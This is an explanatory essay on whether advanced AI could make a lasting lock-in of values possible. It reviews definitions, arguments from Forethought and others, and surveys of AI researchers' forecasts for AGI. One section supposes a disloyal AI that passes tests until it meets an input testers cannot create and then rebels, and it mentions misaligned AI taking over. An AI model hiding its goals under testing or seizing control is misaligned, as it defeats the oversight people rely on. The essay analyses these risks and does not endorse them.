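# When AI Could Make a Lasting Lock-in of Values Possible: Forecasts and Expert Views

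## The claim and its parts

Value lock-in is a hypothetical point after which a civilisation's most powerful actors hold a much narrower range of values than before and are very unlikely to move outside it for a very long time. It has never happened on a world scale. Rulers have died, heirs have changed course, and foreign armies have ended regimes whose founders meant them to last for ever. Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence could remove these sources of change, and that a government, a small group or an AI system could then fix the values that govern the world for millennia or longer. Many respected researchers and forecasters expect AI of roughly the required kind within a few decades. If both groups are right, lock-in may become possible within the lifetimes of people now alive.

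Much of the interest in lock-in comes from longtermism. In a 2022 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill described longtermism as the view that making the distant future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". Longtermists therefore have reason to care about an event that could settle the long-term future in one go. The same methods that could entrench a tyranny might also protect democratic voting or basic human rights.

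### What counts as lock-in

The most exact definition comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, an essay that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman first posted in October 2022 and that Forethought, a research centre for AI strategy, published in 2023. They say a feature of the world locks in when its long-run state is notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have any serious probability afterwards. Human extinction would count under this general definition. In *global value lock-in*, the feature is the values of the powerful. Many different values might win out before the lock-in, but afterwards every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt a value from outside it. The lock-in may eventually end, but it must last for at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the long-run future is.

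Finnveden and colleagues use "very unlikely" to describe what an imagined observer would expect, not any particular person's degree of belief. This observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course, and treats only truly unpredictable things, such as the weather, as random. An institution is very stable if the observer would give it a very high chance of lasting a very long time. An ordinary forecaster, who knows much less, can then say that an institution is "50% likely to be very stable", meaning that the forecaster cannot tell whether the observer would call it very stable.

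The philosopher Toby Ord had used the term differently. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorted existential catastrophes, meaning events that destroy humanity's potential, by whether they lock in a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. In the wording that Finnveden and colleagues quote from the book, lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". That wording is hard to apply if, for example, a council of AI systems has full power to rewrite its own charter but was built to be averse to ever doing so. One must first decide whether the council counts as able to change course. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this question because their definition requires only that change be improbable. They acknowledge that it therefore puts a rash decision to freeze one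 person's current opinions in the same class as a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it will probably not change its mind, though it remains open to doing so. The short entry *Value lock-in* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, is closer to Ord's wording and describes values that "can no longer be altered". The 2022 definition is better for forecasting because one can attach a number to an improbable change more easily than to an impossible one.

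Ordinary regime entrenchment is much smaller in scale than lock-in, because it only makes a government harder to remove for years or decades. Nazi Germany is an example. Hitler wanted a Thousand-Year Reich and crushed the opposition at home, but his regime fell after twelve years when Germany lost the war. An example of lock-in has to be imaginary, such as an AI-run institution with uncontested military and economic power that makes the whole world revere one religion, and still enforces the same reading of the same scriptures a million years later. Stable totalitarianism, in which a totalitarian regime lasts for many centuries or indefinitely, lies between these cases. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from 80,000 Hours, discusses it as a danger in its own right. A surveillance system that helps a president stay in power for the next decade is evidence of entrenchment. It bears on lock-in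 only to the extent that it would outlast that president, the successors and the country's rivals.

### From the singleton to *What We Owe the Future*

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a political form the idea could take. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would "eventually" form a singleton, and wrote that it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies developed in the right way. He listed AI as one of several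 possible routes, along with molecular nanotechnology, and gave no date for any of them.

The economist Bryan Caplan approached the subject through the history of dictatorship in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Previewing the argument on the blog site Econlib (2005), he argued that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it manages succession, but that while free countries exist, it must either expose potential successors to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind. He therefore saw the technological danger as "anything that helps solve the problem of succession", a description that covers both life extension and AI. He saw the political danger as movement towards world government. In a passage reprinted on Econlib (2008), he put the chance at 5% that a totalitarian regime would come to rule the whole world within the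 next millennium and then survive for at least ten centuries.

Ord included such outcomes in the general study of existential risk, looking at the next few centuries. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he granted that an inescapable dystopia "may still sound technologically impossible for now", but added that "not much would need to change" from present trends.

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published both a dated AI forecast and a lock-in argument in his series of essays on the "most important century". *AI Timelines* gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. A separate essay, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, argued that digital people, meaning computer simulations of human minds, need not age or die, and that whoever ran their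 virtual environment could program it to reset whenever a new ruler or religion was about to take over. Karnofsky expected that "AI advances this century could quickly lead to digital people".

Karnofsky's case had much stronger support for its dates than for its claim about lock-in. The dates drew on a survey of AI researchers, a model of training costs and several other technical reports. The lock-in claim had little support beyond the passage that made it, and Karnofsky wrote that he was "not aware of many in-depth analyses" of the idea. He also agreed with critics that the group of people discussing these questions was small, homogeneous and insular.

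Jess Riedel, a physicist, worked on the half of the claim that lacked support. In *Value lock-in notes* (2021), Riedel assumed an artificial general intelligence with stable goals and argued that it could permanently fix its values, which could then largely dictate how the world develops. When anyone might build such an agent is a separate question. Riedel's 2022 essay with Finnveden and Shulman makes the same kind of conditional argument.

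MacAskill brought the claim to a general readership in August 2022 with *What We Owe the Future*, whose fourth chapter deals with value lock-in. The economist Robin Hanson (2022) quoted some of its central passages in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. In them, MacAskill wrote that a world that had converged on a single value system would have "much less pressure on those values to change", and he urged as much moral progress as possible before any point of lock-in. His ideal was a "long reflection", a safe and stable period for debate. He told 80,000 Hours that once AI does research and development, our lifetimes might see the equivalent of "thousands of years of technological advancement", and power might become concentrated in one company, one country or the AI systems themselves. MacAskill was firmer about timing in a later essay, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, where he listed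 AGI-enforced institutions among events "fairly likely to occur within our lifetimes".

So the forecast horizon shrank from "eventually", or a thousand years, to a lifetime. Much of that change seems to come from new expectations about AI. Succession, outside rivals and surveillance had already been discussed by 2008. Riedel and his co-authors added a detailed technical argument that values could survive for much longer than a thousand years, but that argument is not a reason to expect AI sooner.

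### The AI milestones

Forecasters differ on which event they are dating. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the work people do, at least as well and as cheaply. Finnveden and colleagues use a strict definition, under which it must be possible to build a system that performs all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They do not require superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), because they think the argument works without it.

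Others use "AGI" more loosely. In 2026 Ord noted in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that a recent *Nature* article had argued that existing frontier systems already count as AGI. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher. He compares the threshold to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see plainly from the valley, but once the mist thickens around them, they can't say at which step they entered it. This looseness matters for lock-in because someone who says that AGI has arrived, in the *Nature* article's sense, is not claiming that anyone can yet replace every official, soldier and engineer of a state with machines.

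Surveys of AI researchers use *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also use *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could take over every occupation completely. Of the terms used in these surveys, HLMI is the closest to AGI in the strict sense.

*Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns consequences, which authors describe differently. Karnofsky means AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Ord means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Such AI might arrive before AGI, if a system with gaps in its abilities were good enough at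 research to change the world, or after AGI, if firms and governments were slow to use AGI.

Most forecasts reach the public as a *median*, which can mean two things. One person's median is the year by which that person gives the event a 50% chance. A group's median is the middle answer, with half the members' answers earlier and half later. Either can make a forecast look much more certain than it is, because it leaves out the range of dates considered possible. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years, meaning he gives a 10% chance that it comes within three years and another 10% that it takes more than a century.

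### From a date for AGI to a chance of lock-in

The claim about lock-in has two parts: a forecast that AGI will exist by some date, and a conditional argument that lock-in becomes feasible once it does. Surveys, cost models and trends in AI performance are evidence about when AGI will arrive, but they don't show that lock-in would follow. A researcher's forecast of HLMI by mid-century is therefore not an opinion on whether lock-in is feasible. Whether values could last for a million years depends on questions such as how faithfully machines can store a set of goals, whether AI systems would keep to those goals as they learned, and why past regimes fell.

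Some people accept one part of the claim and doubt the other. Hanson wrote *The Age of Em*, a book about a world of digital minds, but he objected to Karnofsky that digital life alone gives no reason to expect lock-in soon. He argued that expecting it would require either a government over the whole civilisation or a world in which defence takes far fewer resources than attack. Someone could also consistently accept the conditional argument and expect AGI only in the next century.

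Even a sound conditional argument stops at feasibility. Finnveden and colleagues say that their claims are mostly about what would be possible, and allow that almost nobody might choose to build an ultra-stable institution whose goal its own founders could not later change. The route from an AGI forecast to a forecast of lock-in therefore has several steps:

- date of feasibility = date of AGI + interval
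- chance of lock-in = chance that it becomes feasible × chance that someone then tries × chance that the attempt succeeds

The *interval* is the time between the arrival of AGI and the point at which lock-in becomes feasible. Finnveden and colleagues say that developers might need more time after AGI arrives to build AI with the right stabilising characteristics, which would make the interval positive. They also find it plausible that AI well below human level in some areas, or some combination of other technologies, would be enough for lock-in, which would then become feasible before AGI.

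Adding the median interval between AGI and feasibility to the median date for AGI does not generally give the median date for feasibility. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, with a median wait of ten years, and the interval independently follows the same pattern, the median wait for feasibility is about 24 years, not 20, because a long delay at either step can make the total wait much longer. The two steps may also depend on each other. If AI takes over AI research, the same burst of progress could bring AGI forward and shorten the interval.

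The chances in the second line multiply, so the final figure can be low even when one step is likely. To use invented numbers, a 60% chance that lock-in becomes feasible this century, a 50% chance that someone then tries it and a 20% chance that the attempt succeeds give a 6% chance overall. Someone who agreed about AI timelines but put the chance of success at 80% would arrive at 24%.

Lock-in might also happen without anyone trying to bring it about. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that values could settle by default in a world that had already invented all the major technologies, where people no longer died of old age and anyone could cheaply give an AI system any goal. Or a dominant power might secure its position for a few decades, use that time to secure it for a few centuries, and decide only gradually what it wanted to preserve. Lock-in would then have no clear date, even if it lasted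 as long as lock-in from a sudden seizure of power.

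## Why AGI is treated as the threshold

Finnveden and colleagues begin their case for AGI as the threshold by listing the reasons past states have failed to stay stable and asking whether each would still apply once machines could do all the work of government. A lasting institution, they say, must keep an exact record of its values and go on acting on them without value drift, meaning unintended change in the goals it pursues. It must also be strong enough that nobody can overthrow it.

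### Why regimes have fallen

The essay names four causes of collapse, which overlap and may not be the only ones. The first is foreign intervention. Spanish conquistadors and their native allies ended the Aztec empire when it was about a century old, and outsiders can unsettle a state without invading it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Second, leaders age and die, and in democracies each generation of voters replaces the last. Third, new technology can change which values prosper. Farming favoured hierarchy by bringing people together in larger groups, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Fourth, coups and revolutions can topple a regime, and many succeed because soldiers and police join in or stand aside.

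Recent autocracies give some idea of how much each cause matters. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers the 181 leaders of 123 non-monarchic authoritarian regimes between 1992 and 2019. Among leaders who had ruled for at least 20 years, death in office was the most common way out, at 31%. Revolts removed 24% and coups 10%, while foreign occupation was rare.

A leader's death seldom brings down the regime, however. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor had earlier studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, and found that the regime remained intact through the following year in 87% of cases, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a news release from Michigan State University. They also wrote in Good Authority, a political science site, that coups occurred in only 6% of the years in which a leader died in office, compared with 32% of those in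 which an autocrat left in another way. Ending ageing might not keep dictators in power much longer either. Finnveden and colleagues cite a then unpublished analysis by the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, in which the average dictator would stay only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because something else would remove them.

Over very long periods, succession matters much more. A regime with an 87% chance of surviving each handover, and one handover every 30 years, would have about a 1% chance of surviving all 33 handovers in a millennium. A regime that survives may also change its values. Caplan thought succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. So immortality would help a regime become permanent, but only if the other causes of collapse were also removed.

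AGI could remove several obstacles to lasting lock-in at once. AI systems need not age, and copies kept in many places would survive any accident or assassination. AI soldiers, police and officials who shared the regime's goals would not join a coup, and with a large enough advantage in force they could defeat any revolt. New technology would stop disrupting the political order once people had invented everything important, or perhaps much sooner if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help a weak faction catch up. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

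AGI would not by itself remove foreign rivals. Finnveden and colleagues therefore assume a world government or something similar, and claim only that enough of the world's powers could set one up if they wanted to.

### Keeping an exact record

Written records preserve only a small part of what their writers thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about moral problems that later technologies created. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds and consult them. These might be emulations (computer copies of human brains) or new AI systems that had discussed difficult cases at length with its founders.

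A stored mind is a very long string of bits, and hardware faults occasionally flip a bit. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and take a majority vote. Suppose that each copy of a bit independently has a probability *p* = 0.01 of being wrong. With three copies, the vote fails if at least two are wrong:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 3 times in 10,000. With five copies, at least three must be wrong:

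10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ ≈ 0.00001

The vote now fails about once in 100,000 times. Each extra pair of copies cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 30, so a modest amount of storage makes the vote much more reliable. More efficient codes do better still. A theorem in information theory shows that, for long enough messages, the chance of error can be made arbitrarily small while lengthening the message by only a constant factor.

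Voting works only while most copies are right, so the system must repair errors before they build up. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of going bad each year and stays bad unless repaired. After 50 years without repair, each copy has about a 40% chance of being bad, and a vote among three gives the wrong answer about 34% of the time. If the system resets all three copies to the majority value every year, the chance of losing the bit within 50 years is only about 1.5%.

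In a forum discussion of the essay, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage would keep the chance of any error in a petabyte (a million gigabytes) below 1% for a billion years. Finnveden used a published error rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, and assumed that errors would be repaired daily.

| Copies of each bit | Outcome after a billion years |
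|---|---|
| 1 | A given bit has a 0.4% chance of surviving unchanged |
| 3 | A given bit almost certainly survives, but the petabyte has a million or so errors |
| 5 | The whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of being intact |

Keeping copies in different places helps protect data from earthquakes and careless deletions. Finnveden assumed five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on any day and each replaced within a day if it failed, and calculated a 99.96% chance that at least one would always be working. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage. Trammell wondered whether that burden would weaken a civilisation against its rivals. Finnveden replied that the burden would be small if only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, needed this protection.

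The calculation assumes that a working civilisation supplies electricity and new hardware, and that failures are independent. The second assumption would not hold in a worldwide war or if every machine had the same design fault. If both assumptions hold, the calculation supports the authors' judgment that this part of their argument seems "solid".

### Acting on the record

Error correction protects the data and can ensure that a program runs as written, but it does not guarantee that the program will interpret new situations as the founders would have wished. For example, a charter might require democratic decisions, and the population might later include digital people who can each make a thousand copies of themselves before an election. Even if every bit of the charter is intact, the AI officials could disagree about who has a vote.

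Human values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought that new experiences can change, and AGI's values might be similar. Finnveden and colleagues therefore describe how an institution could keep pursuing the same goals even if individual AI systems sometimes drifted from them. If an AI system instead kept its goals in a separate file, unaffected by anything it learned, protecting that file would prevent most of the drift.

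The institution could frequently return its AI workers to a well-tested state, and start a fresh copy of the original system for any important or unfamiliar decision. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret the US Constitution. The fresh copy would still have to learn about the present, and how it learned might sway its judgment, so the institution could give several copies the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. Copies that knew less could supervise those that knew more, looking for reasoning the original would have rejected. To counter drift that is effectively random, the institution could have many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge independently and take a majority vote.

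The institution could also test its AI systems in simulated crises. But a disloyal system might behave well until it encountered an input the testers could not produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number, and then rebel. The essay proposes supervising a system closely whenever such an input appears, and developing tools that read its goals from its internal computations.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI and philosophy, raised a harder problem in the forum discussion. Dai imagined a civilisation devoted to producing as much pleasure as possible, where one of the AI systems finds a convincing but wrong argument for a more efficient way to do so. The argument relies on a flaw in reasoning that all the systems share. Majority voting doesn't protect against this, because it works only when errors are independent. If there is a 1% chance that the original design would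 accept the argument, there is the same chance that a thousand identical copies would all accept it.

Finnveden broadly agreed that this is an open question for any civilisation that wants to keep thinking about its values, though such a civilisation could reduce the danger by repeating its reasoning under varied conditions. A civilisation that cared only about constancy could be "unreasonably conservative", giving most AI systems narrow jobs and letting none of them do anything resembling philosophy, though Finnveden said this seemed a bad idea. Dai also doubted that one could stop philosophy without stopping technology, since people often have to settle philosophical questions before they can use a new technology safely. An institution might well be able to stop both, but fewer founders would want to build one that did.

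All these methods work only if the founders can give an AI system their values. Doing this reliably is the alignment problem, which remains unsolved. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. The founders would not have to align superintelligent systems, since the argument does not depend on them. A dominant institution could ban competing AI, which would let it use methods too slow and expensive for a company in a race. Its founders might also accept an AI system that mostly shared their values if the alternative were to trust an endless series of human successors.

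The philosopher Michael Plant pointed out in the same discussion that this seems to conflict with the warnings of AI pessimists, who expect alignment to fail. Finnveden replied that most pessimists accept that alignment is possible in principle. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, who expects people to fail because they will not have a century and unlimited attempts. This is a fair defence of a claim about feasibility, but it makes the claim less useful as a forecast. To become dominant, a group might need trustworthy AI before it had the time and security to work on alignment slowly. If misaligned AI took over instead, it would face its own alignment problem whenever it built a successor, so its values might not last either.

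Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this step than about storage. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could, for practical purposes, eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

### Holding off everyone else

The last condition concerns threats that don't come from the institution's own AI systems. Finnveden and colleagues assume a *dominant institution*, which has uncontested military and economic power and can produce as many loyal AI systems as it needs.

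They consider natural disasters a minor threat, citing Ord's estimate that natural catastrophes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity's future this century. But at that rate humanity would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a million years, so the argument requires an AI civilisation to be much hardier than ours. There are good reasons to think it would be. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly because their dust could block the sun for years and destroy crops. Machines with nuclear power would not need crops, and biological diseases would not affect them.

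The essay's most thorough safeguard against human opponents, short of replacing the whole population, is to have a loyal AI system for each person that watches them at all times. In 2022, hiring chips with about the computing power of a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour, so watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or around seven times the output of the world economy. The authors expect this to become affordable because computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade in the past, and because AGI could make the world far richer. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, since the institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into space. Their main uncertainty is whether hackers could do more damage in a world with such centralised power.

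The authors think this part of the argument is solid too, though it assumes the institution is already dominant. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up economic growth and new technology. Lasting for billions or trillions of years would be harder. Complex life on Earth will probably die out within one to two billion years as the sun changes, so the institution would have to spread into space, where it might meet aliens at least as powerful as itself. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they regard a probability of at least 20% as fairly robust. These estimates cover only whether such stability is feasible.

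### Rot and competition

Hanson doubts that immortality would produce stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he notes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal in the same sense, but it "consistently rots". In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson explains that as programmers add features and adapt a system to new hardware, its parts depend on one another in more ways. Each further change becomes harder, until the owners discard the system and write a new one. He sees similar decay in legal codes, older firms and empires, and suggests that a world government might decay too.

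Historical evidence supports him in part, since states seem to become more fragile with age, but only for a time. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, a 2023 study of 324 states across five millennia, Marten Scheffer and colleagues found that a premodern state's risk of coming to an end rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, with some states lasting for millennia. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, the archaeologist Tim Kohler said of droughts and other outside shocks that "often they are just triggers", whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. This is a problem for any argument that works through a list of causes, because an institution could remove every familiar trigger and still grow so brittle that a small, unfamiliar one would bring it down.

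One reply is that, in Hanson's own account, software rots because people keep changing it to suit a changing world. An institution could avoid much of that pressure by stopping the world from changing or by repeatedly returning to an earlier version of itself, but not if it wanted growth and discovery. In a later Forethought essay, MacAskill replies more generally that constant change in the past does not mean constant change forever, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The analogy shows that a long period of disorder can end, but it gives no reason to think that societies have stable states to settle into.

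Hanson's other objection, which he had also made to Karnofsky, is that immortals might go on competing with one another. He thinks only Bostrom's scenario, of those in MacAskill's book, comes close to producing a permanent takeover. In that scenario, one AI system improves so quickly that it overpowers everyone else, and Hanson has long been sceptical of it.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky says he believes lock-in is a real possibility, but he sees the same weakness. He argues that technology could remove most sources of change, including death, the turnover of generations, natural shocks and the limits on what a government can monitor. He thinks competition between societies is less likely to disappear, because digital societies could attack one another as human ones do. Competition might end if the first developer of advanced AI gained the equivalent of several centuries'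 lead in technology, if the great powers divided up space between them, or if settlements in space proved much easier to defend than to attack. Similarly, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi finds it difficult to see how competitive pressure could end without at least one of world government, strong coordination between many states, or a strong advantage for defenders.

Lock-in does not strictly require a single world power. If defence had a lasting advantage, several powers could each preserve their own values behind secure borders, as MacAskill also suggests. Karnofsky thought that if competition continued, the most ambitious and aggressive digital beings might fill most of the galaxy. That too would leave a narrow range of values dominant, though perhaps nobody would have chosen them. Karnofsky said he was "far from confident" in his thinking on this.

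In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson wrote that a world government of any existing kind probably wouldn't last long. He worried more about futarchy, a system he favours, in which people vote on goals and betting markets determine which policies would achieve them. A world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself might be good at preventing the rise of rivals. His doubts about lock-in therefore rest partly on the incompetence of present governments, which AGI might well fix. Hanson also expects any power that dominates Earth to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. That would rule out permanent lock-in, but Finnveden and colleagues require lock-in to last only millions of years.

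### If reflection leads to the same place

Finnveden and colleagues also allow that all institutions with serious philosophical ambitions might eventually behave in much the same way, whatever values they started with. This could happen if there are objective moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover. It could also happen if, in a very large universe, agents who reason alike have grounds to act on a compromise between all their values, an idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The choices of the first powerful institutions would then matter much less, because their successors would reach the same position anyway. This convergence would not count as lock-in under the paper's definition, because the outcome would never have been notably uncertain.

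Convergence would apply only to institutions that kept reflecting. One that banned certain philosophical questions could keep peculiar or even incoherent values indefinitely, and the authors can only hope that such institutions would be rare. MacAskill's Forethought essay gives a reason for pessimism. Moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views in open debate, and a world dictator would never have to hear an opposing argument.

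## Surveys of AI researchers

If lock-in requires AGI, AI researchers' forecasts of when AGI will arrive can help estimate when lock-in could happen. The largest repeated survey of these researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led since 2016.

### How the survey works

The first wave of the survey, in 2016, went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It drew 352 replies, a 21% response rate, according to *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. A second wave in the summer of 2022 drew 738 replies, or 17%. For the third, in October 2023, the team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six venues the previous year, and offered each person $50 for a survey of about 15 minutes. They had 18,459 working addresses and received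 2,778 replies, or 15%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

To keep the survey short, the team put most questions to a random subset of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labour. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability.

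The team then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that person *i*'s curve gives to the milestone by year *t*, the combined forecast is the plain average over all *n* people:

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, not the middle researcher's answer. If three people gave a milestone a 5%, 10% and 90% chance of happening by 2050, the average would be 35%, while the middle answer would be 10%.

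| Average chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% for HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% for full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% for full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, little more than a year later. The 2023 survey recruited from more venues, but that doesn't explain the jump, because respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's. The release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is a more likely cause. The 2016 survey's 10% date, 2025, has passed without HLMI, but this is only weak evidence against a forecast that gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by then.

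### Every task or every occupation

The 2023 respondents put full automation of labour 69 years later than HLMI, and the gap was more than 60 years in both earlier waves. The two dates should have been nearly the same, with full automation arriving no later than HLMI. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do everything a surgeon does. The team assigned the two questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of respondents can't explain the gap.

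Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suspect that the wording mattered. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation had first estimated when four jobs would be automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. They most often named computing and mathematical jobs, which are close to their own work. Thinking first about the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs.

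Another explanation is that some respondents may have considered adoption when answering the second question, even though both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's definition excludes. Alexander suspects that many respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. He compares them to the people in a 2010 poll who were more willing to let "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals".

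Respondents also said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same rate, the median respondent's area would reach human level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 years forecast for full automation. It only weakly supports the earlier date, since AI could reach human level in many separate research areas and still be unable to do every task.

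One could therefore quote either 2047 or 2116 from the same survey as the year by which researchers give AI a 50% chance of matching people at everything. The claim that researchers expect AGI within a few decades relies on the earlier date, which is the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski (2024) checked 20 publications that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave at least one of the two forecasts, and six of those gave only the one for HLMI.

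### How far respondents disagree

Adamczewski also examined the raw answers. Among respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years. The 15th percentile was 7 years and the 85th was 50, so the dates ran from 2030 to 2073 even without the most extreme 30% of respondents. For full automation of labour, the 15th and 85th percentiles were 20 and 200 years. The narrow band around the average curve in the published charts measures only how precisely the survey estimated the average, so it would be narrow in any large survey, however much respondents disagreed.

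The form of the question had a large effect here too. The median respondent asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI said 20, but the median respondent asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years said 30%. The curves fitted to the answers reached 50% after 17 years for people asked for years and after 34 years for people asked for probabilities. The 2047 date combines both groups' answers.

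Adamczewski proposes replacing the two headline dates with a single forecast that gives equal weight to the answers about tasks and occupations. He also takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean, and replaces the survey's gamma curves with curves that pass exactly through each respondent's three points. The gamma curves sometimes fitted badly. For example, one respondent gave a 90% probability for 150 years ahead, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Correcting this barely changed the combined results, while the other two changes affected them considerably. His forecast gives a 20% chance that AI can do all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

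Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that merging the two questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the middle value is better than the average. His 2073 is a compromise between incompatible answers, and few respondents may have held a view close to it. When respondents gave probabilities of full automation by 2080 or 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. But his range is a fairer summary than any single year. He also makes a good point against keeping the two questions apart, because the original authors had already merged two ways of asking that gave very different dates.

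### The 2012–2013 survey

Before 2016, the most quoted figure came from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. This is a much lower bar than Grace's, since it leaves out some professions and doesn't require the machine to be cheaper. They contacted 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied.

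| Group | Replies | Middle answer for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Participants in conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

Participants in the AGI conferences strongly influenced the overall date of 2040, since they supplied 42% of the replies. They had chosen to attend a meeting about AGI that Müller and Bostrom hosted. The computer scientist Toby Walsh raised this objection in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), pointing out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts. However, the most cited authors gave a date only ten years later, so the sample affected the date less than one might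 expect.

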